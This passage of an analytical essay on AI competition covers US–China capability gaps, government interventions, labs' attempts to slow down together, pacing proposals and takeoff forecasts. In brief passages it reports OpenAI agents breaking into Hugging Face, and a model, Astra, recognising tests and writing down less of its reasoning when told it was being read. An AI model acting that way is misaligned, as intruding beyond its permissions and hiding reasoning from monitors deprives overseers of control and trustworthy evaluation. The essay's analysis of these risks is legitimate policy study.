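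Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best public American models at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. An analyst quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* said the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

Tests of more dangerous skills gave a different result. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing centres, tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known software flaws. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best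 American models reached step 28.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

The public rankings have kept changing since. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot's next model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so new American models account for only part of the difference.

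Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the gap between open and closed models is often a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. It also matters because it is roughly how long a new ability stays under its developer's control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, about seven for visual reasoning in September and six to seven for hacking in October. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

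### Why published gaps differ so much

In April 2026, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the American lead over China at two or three months, while CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, but public questions and answers tend to end up in training data, sometimes by accident.

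Easy tests also hide gaps between models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of high-school mathematics competition problems and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a harder test, which CAISI had kept private and which involved rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence based on a benchmark where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. Neither figure measures how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

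Converting scores into months adds another uncertainty. In the May table, Kimi K2.6 was nearly eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about eight months at a rate of one point a month. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.6 five months before Kimi K2.6 came out, so comparing those two models gives a gap of five months. The error range on Kimi K2.6's score runs from below the score of GPT-5 (August 2025) almost to that of GPT-5.5 Pro. The errors for different models are probably related, so the real uncertainty is smaller than this range suggests, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means very little.

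The date of the measurement can matter as much as the method. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches what the leader released four months earlier. On release day the follower is four months behind. Just before its next release it is ten months behind, and its average lag is seven months. UK AISI and CAISI mostly compare release dates, so they measure a follower's lag when it is smallest. This may be why people announce that China has caught up whenever a new Chinese model appears.

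Testers can also have interests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI, a government agency that may have a political agenda, found a widening gap in spring 2026, while Artificial Analysis found a roughly steady one. Chinese developers have an incentive to understate the gap. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private programming test.

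Measured gaps between developers leave out unreleased models, which is the most serious omission for a pivotal act. If the leader uses each new model internally for five months before selling it, and the follower releases its models as soon as it can, a measured gap of four months means a real gap of nine. Benchmarks also score one copy of a model at a time, but a developer with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies.

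An unreleased model gives its owner a lead only while nobody steals it. *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek outlet Newsit, summarises a Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attackers but not the spies of a foreign state. A theft by such spies wouldn't show up in any public benchmark.

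A model that trails the leader can still do harm. In Epoch AI's October tests, GLM-5.3, an open model, studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Anyone defending against such attacks has to worry about what the follower's AI can do, even if the leader's is much better.

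### When two laboratories find the same thing

Discoveries provide some evidence about the models that benchmarks can't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. AI produced both proofs. The problem is an algebraic analogue of whether P equals NP, and had been open since the late 1970s.

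Less than two weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found the weaknesses in cryptography described earlier. They said they had found them "in recent months" and would not publish the exact dates. Both companies used unreleased models, so this is about the closest thing to a public comparison of the models each had not yet released.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, because researchers with the same literature and methods become able to solve the same problems at about the same time. Researchers at AI companies read the same papers, move between companies and know which problems would impress people. The companies also train their models on much of the same text.

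A shared release date is weak evidence that the two companies were tied. OpenAI could hardly have begun work on VP ≠ VNP after seeing Anthropic's announcement, so it probably had a proof already and chose to publish it when Anthropic did. The release shows only that each company had a proof by 23 November, and either might have had one for weeks. The dates when each company found the cryptographic weaknesses are also unknown. They matter because a month in which only one company could break an important code might be enough to do a great deal of damage.

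People also remember simultaneous discoveries more readily than those nobody matched. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. No other laboratory announced the same results at the same time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from Anthropic alone. The company may have been ahead in these cases, or nobody else may have tried the same problems.

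The two joint cases therefore make it unlikely that either company was a year ahead of the other in late 2026 at the kind of work involved, though one could have led by several weeks and perhaps by a few months. The cases compare two American companies, so they provide little evidence about China. Also, once somebody announces that a discovery is possible, others know where to look. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

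### How the US government treated powerful AI

Christiano argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly states would respond to a laboratory approaching overwhelming power. No laboratory has come close to such power yet, but the US government has intervened several times over much weaker systems.

According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government and Anthropic fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the military's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. In this case the government was trying to get more use out of a capability, not to contain it.

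In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned of AI-powered cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as saying the timeline was months, not years. An executive order that month created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

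The government then went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies that may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

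The third episode came in December. OpenAI and Anthropic had been consulting the government on what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately answer questions about it. The companies appeared to be continuing tests, and they argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

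These events support Christiano's view that a government can act before it sees a superintelligence. Officials used an existing law to take two commercial products off the market within weeks of an international warning. They seem very unlikely to ignore a company that is about to become able to disable every data centre in the world.

They support him less on the response's strength. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days. After a model is withdrawn from customers, the laboratory could also keep running it in its own offices, where a company would presumably prepare a pivotal act. In December the NSA reportedly made a request rather than trying to issue an order, and the companies seem to have declined at least part of it. The framework also has gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the framework covers certain closed models but reportedly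 not open ones so far.

The government also depended on the companies for information. It knew about the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies reported them promptly. A laboratory that intended to use such a discovery against its rivals would have kept it secret, and officials might not have found out in time. Segal notes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than their regulators do. He also notes that the US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024.

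Christiano's prediction was partly about foreign governments, which couldn't use American law to restrain an American laboratory. None of the three episodes tests that part of it, but they suggest that a company's own government would probably get involved long before the company could act alone. The government might stop the project, though after its dispute with Anthropic it seems just as likely to want the capability for itself.

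Governments may also respond to an imagined lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that officials discount benchmarks showing China behind because they suspect it has a hidden advantage in talent, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn that into equally powerful AI. If officials set policy out of fear, a larger measured lead won't necessarily reassure them.

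### Why a technical lead need not become power

Having the best AI doesn't guarantee that a country can impose what it wants on the world. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, divides the process into stages. A country first has to develop and deploy better AI. The AI then has to give it an advantage in a particular contest, and somebody needs a plan, which Lohn calls a theory of victory, for turning that advantage into the result the country wants despite an opponent's efforts to prevent it. Failure at any stage makes the earlier successes much less useful.

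Lohn considers eight types of advantage and expects AI to be decisive in some, and to help a lot, help very little or even do harm in others. Shortages, bottlenecks and countermeasures limit how often AI can be decisive, and Lohn thinks the lead may also be too small and short-lived to be decisive. The gaps measured in 2026 are consistent with that, at least for publicly available models.

The American atomic monopoly illustrates a lead without a theory of victory. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States moved bombers to Britain, but it used cargo planes to get food and coal into the city. The bomb may well have discouraged Stalin from shooting those planes down, but it didn't give Truman an acceptable way to open the roads, because destroying Soviet cities would have been grossly disproportionate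 to the dispute.

The kinds of plan Lohn describes include dominance, in which the stronger side enforces its will, and denial, which keeps an adversary from reaching its goals. A pivotal act would be an extreme form of denial. The United States already practises a mild form by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Tom's Hardware cites reports that tighter rules on renting chips elsewhere in Asia have delayed new models from Z.ai, and that American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' output. The site suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

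That is a worthwhile gain if the aim is to stay ahead, but it leaves a rival less than a year behind, with a strong motive to find substitutes. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei chips. The restrictions have also taken a great power years of lawmaking and diplomacy. To count as a pivotal act, denial would have to stop Chinese projects and everyone else's, and keep them stopped.

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that RAND summarises, gives a more hopeful account of what a government could do with a lead. It predicts that most important discoveries will come from companies and universities using commercial AI, and will spread quickly, including to America's rivals. The government can still benefit in the short period before they spread, but only if it has people ready to recognise a breakthrough, judge its uses and apply it before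 others do. The essay calls this capacity a "conversion machine" and argues that Washington should build one.

The cryptographic weaknesses show how much conversion can involve. Neither company has said it found a practical way to break the codes that protect its rivals, but suppose one had. To read its rivals' secrets, it would need their encrypted messages, which intelligence agencies collect and AI companies normally don't. To sabotage its rivals, it might forge the signature on a software update to install malicious code. It would have to do this to every serious project at nearly the same time, since the first victim to notice would warn the others, and new codes without the weakness were already available. Afterwards it would still have to keep the projects from starting again.

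Lohn and the Foreign Affairs essay both describe competition in which people do most of this work. Much of it is planning, persuading and writing software, which an AGI might do in days. The conversion stage would then be shorter, and a lead of several months could be worth more than it was in 2026. An AGI couldn't speed up the other parts nearly as much. For example, inspectors need someone with legal authority or soldiers to get them into the buildings where chips are kept.

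## Attempts by rival laboratories to slow down together

Even if no laboratory can stop the others, they might slow down together. A slow takeoff should help, because the companies can see the danger growing before it becomes overwhelming. During 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly backed a slower pace. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each held up training for a few weeks, at different times, but the companies had no common limit on their pace.

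### From the July letter to the November essays

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thought that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Six months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 employees of AI companies published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. They complained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once.

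The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought it better to have a plan than to panic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, valued the letter for creating common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about the problem and knows that the others know. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where a company would slow down if it were confident that its rivals would too, but it doesn't restrain a company that prefers to race whatever the others do.

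*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training.

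The break-in was one of two reasons for slowing down that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave on 12 September. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
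3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman said within hours that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow the race, because a laboratory can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Its rivals would also know less about how far ahead it is.

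On 29 September President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a supervising board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each company may choose its own evaluator and method.

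The next proposals came on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law and described what Anthropic had already done towards it. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They also said that OpenAI would rather never build one than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

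### What the companies gave up

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and could be extended if security and alignment weren't good enough by January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

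UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei admitted would make up for some but by no means all of the delay. After studying internal data and interviewing staff, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six still makes 1.77 times as much progress as it did the year before.

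Anthropic's use of the time is perhaps better evidence of a change than the delay itself. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than a hundred others. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training its most sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. A company could do most of this without delaying a model, but it would then have to take engineers off work that had a deadline.

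Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account, points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date, and that new models still came out on 22 September and 9 November. It also mentions a larger sacrifice, which Amodei described in October when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months.

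On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. Each company slowed down while the other was free to continue. This may have been useful for safety at each company, but it isn't the joint slowdown that both were asking for.

### Why slowing alone gets more expensive

A laboratory that pauses loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals with a better model. During a six-week pause, a rival's capability also grows by about 8% if it doubles every year, and by about 160% if it doubles every month.

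According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a lab that pauses for a month today gives its competitors roughly a month's advantage. Once AIs do all of the research and a competitor can run thousands of them around the clock, the same pause may give it several months' worth of research at today's pace, done by AIs that keep improving. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day a human researcher works.

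Gradual progress therefore gives rivals time to coordinate, but they have to give up more to slow down as time passes. Slowing down very early also does little good. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He considers the models of 2026 worth studying. If so, the best time to slow down would be after AIs show the relevant faults but before they take over AI research, and the companies say that AIs are close to taking it over.

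### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products is normally illegal in the United States, because customers lose when rivals stop trying to outdo each other. A court could see two laboratories that agree to postpone their next models much like two airlines that agree not to add flights. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. A lawsuit filed that September alleged an unlawful agreement. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if they think the company would win in court.

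Safety work suffers mostly because information stays inside each company. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A laboratory that has found a dangerous fault can't safely ask whether others will wait while it looks for a solution. Commercial secrecy would keep some of this information inside companies anyway.

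Several people doubted that the companies needed a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman himself said in September that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or a new law before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success.)

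Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, telling Amodei and Altman that their companies had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending that anyone had to suspend antitrust law. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two of them to "agree not to build it". Antitrust law restricts that kind of agreement, and a presidential adviser's social media post would not protect them from a private lawsuit.

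Altman is right that a company can do a lot on its own, including slowing down. But slowing down would be easier if each company could tell the others how long it would wait if they did too, and the antitrust waiver matters for that conversation. A law that set the limit would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

### Washington and Beijing

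According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. They had some reason to, since his plan includes both talking with China and keeping advanced chips from it.

Amodei says that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most in ordinary circumstances. If only American laboratories slowed down, they would use up that lead before gaining the time he wants. Export controls could slow China too, and if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American ones, they would slow down when there was less to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing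 the Frontier Essay* argues that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the question is whether China would push far beyond the current frontier after catching up.

A government that doesn't want to slow down could still prepare to do so. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated and would leave the United States able to slow automated AI research if it proved real. The White House has taken one small step of this kind by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a note to his November essay. The hotline would be useful if one side had to explain a runaway AI to the other, though it can't limit anybody's research.

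### Investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, between Amodei's two essays. Beforehand, Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, observed that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the sale (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A leading laboratory needs enormous sums for chips, which investors provide because they expect growth. If it loses customers because of a slowdown, it has less money for the next model and for safety researchers.

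In a filing submitted on 26 October, a month before the essay, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue. It also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement in such a document can have serious legal consequences, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Going public led to this filing, which is the best evidence of the delay, but it may also have increased the pressure to keep up.

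Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is poor evidence that investors like caution. Anthropic also joined major share indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy its shares, and a six-week delay that investors already knew about should have little effect on the price.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, withholding it loses OpenAI customers and may protect nobody.

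The argument that a laboratory may drop a safeguard because a rival has done so is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company already sells a model that can help an amateur make a weapon, a second such model adds less risk than the first. If the danger is that an AI escapes its developer's control, each additional developer with weak safeguards adds a new chance of disaster. Suppose that four laboratories each run a 1% risk of losing control in a year, and that dropping a safeguard raises this to 5%. The total risk is about 8% if only one laboratory drops it and about 19% if all four do.

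According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic promised in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. The promise still differs from OpenAI's provision in an important way, because it adds some safety if its condition is met, whereas OpenAI's provision removes some. Under both policies, the least careful laboratory has a lot of influence over what the others do, and nobody can use either sensibly without finding out what rivals are really doing.

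### How would a rival know?

The evaluators in Amodei's first step are supposed to solve this. They would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and could report bad news. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that a company's commitment to admit them is credible because it costs money, risks secrets and limits managers' freedom.

According to Mowshowitz, the laboratories have in practice given evaluators less access than employees have. The laboratories have valuable methods to protect, and someone who works inside several competing companies might carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the firms they watch. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but an evaluator who can only publish a report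 has to hope that the company cares about bad publicity.

Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, got some of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as another evaluator. Still, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, though it may have pleased investors.

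Rivals can also test each other's models. Competitors make good testers because they understand the technology and have a strong incentive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Among other things, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

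Tests of models already on sale give little information about the pace of development. To check a slowdown, the companies would have to test each other's unreleased models, and each would then learn how far ahead or behind it was. A company that was behind might speed up, and the exchange could also create antitrust problems. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by telling each company only whether the others were keeping to the limit.

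### Speed limits and capability ceilings

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments before companies train a new model, use it internally, or sell it. It would also require testing by the government or licensed outsiders and let regulators block dangerous models. Its most original part would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

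The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research *s* times as fast as the old model did, then a company that waits *W* days loses

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

because it spends the waiting period on work that the new model would have finished in *W*/*s* days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
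| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day lost | 5 days lost | 8 days lost |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 times | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The rule therefore has little effect on the pace of research until AI contributes a lot to it, which is when people most need time to examine each new model. A 90-day wait would also allow at most about four generations of self-improvement a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The rule's weak point is the boundary between restricted and exempt work. Anthropic's trial exempts work on safety and security, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. The company decides for itself which kind of work it is doing.

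Altman and Brockman's proposal would limit the models' capabilities instead. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

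perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/100, while another splits the word in two and gives each half 1/10. Both give the whole word the same probability, yet the first has a perplexity of 100 and the second 10. Measuring per letter would remove this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

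Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A ceiling based on perplexity could push companies to improve their models in ways it doesn't measure. The proposal also doesn't settle where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Diario TI says the proposal differs from Amodei's plan mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on standards agreed between laboratories and Amodei relies on law. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anybody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

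Another problem with thresholds is that a company can't prove a model safe if the model recognises the test. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell that they were testing it about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A waiting period doesn't depend on a test in the same way, but it ends even if nobody has found the problem.

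### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would raise his rivals' costs. A company that voluntarily hires evaluators has an expense that its competitors don't. If the government then requires everyone to hire them, the companies that can best afford it gain an advantage. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral and commercial supporters of a regulation "bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday alcohol sales benefited both Baptists, who wanted people to stop drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition. Il Foglio thinks that Amodei has both moral and commercial motives.

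Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay but a new company can't. The American Conservative expects such burdens to crush small competitors. Developers of open models might be affected most, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company seeking only protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also delays the leader first. Suppose the runner-up is three months behind, and each waiting period delays the leader by 30 days but not the runner-up, whose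 models only match older ones. After three generations the runner-up has caught up. If the rule also covers models close to the frontier, both companies are delayed equally and the runner-up stays three months behind. Whether a waiting period protects the leader therefore depends largely on how far below the frontier it applies.

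## Forecasts, scenarios and war games

The speed of takeoff without a slowdown affects how much time a slowdown would add and how much a leader could do with a few months' head start. Forecasters have changed their estimates of that speed several times since 2023.

### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's central answer was about three years, with superintelligence one to twelve months after that. ("Could do" means that the AI is clever enough. Businesses might take much longer to use it.)

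The model ranks AIs by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. Investors supply some of the increase, and AIs that help with research supply more and more of the rest.

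Astral Codex Ten quotes an example of how fast the last stage could go. The example assumes that when AGI arrives, doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million years of a researcher's work, a hundred times as much as in the early 2020s. Training an AGI takes so much computing power that a tenth of it could then run 100 million copies. Those copies would do the 4 million years of work in about two weeks.

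The copies would also have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Davidson used a standard formula from economics for this kind of bottleneck. With equal weights, which I have chosen for simplicity, it is

speed of research = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is computing power, *L* is the amount of research labour, and ρ says how well one can replace the other. Davidson set ρ at −0.5. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, a hundred times as much labour makes research 3.3 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it only four times as fast. With ρ at −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and with ρ at −0.1 it is 1,024 times. Nobody has ever had 100 million extra researchers, so nobody knows which value is right.

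Astral Codex Ten tried other settings in the full model, which has sixteen main parameters. Most changes moved the date of takeoff but kept the sharp acceleration, though a set of conservative values removed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, is more critical. It notes that the results depend mostly on highly uncertain guesses about how much research AI can automate, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model.

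Davidson's model put human-level AI at about 2043 and the point when investors would start taking AI seriously at around 2034. These dates have not held up well. The three-year figure is harder to check because people disagree about whether AI can already do 20% of jobs.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, has a much faster takeoff. In it, AIs become better at programming than any human in March 2027, and superintelligence follows about nine months later.

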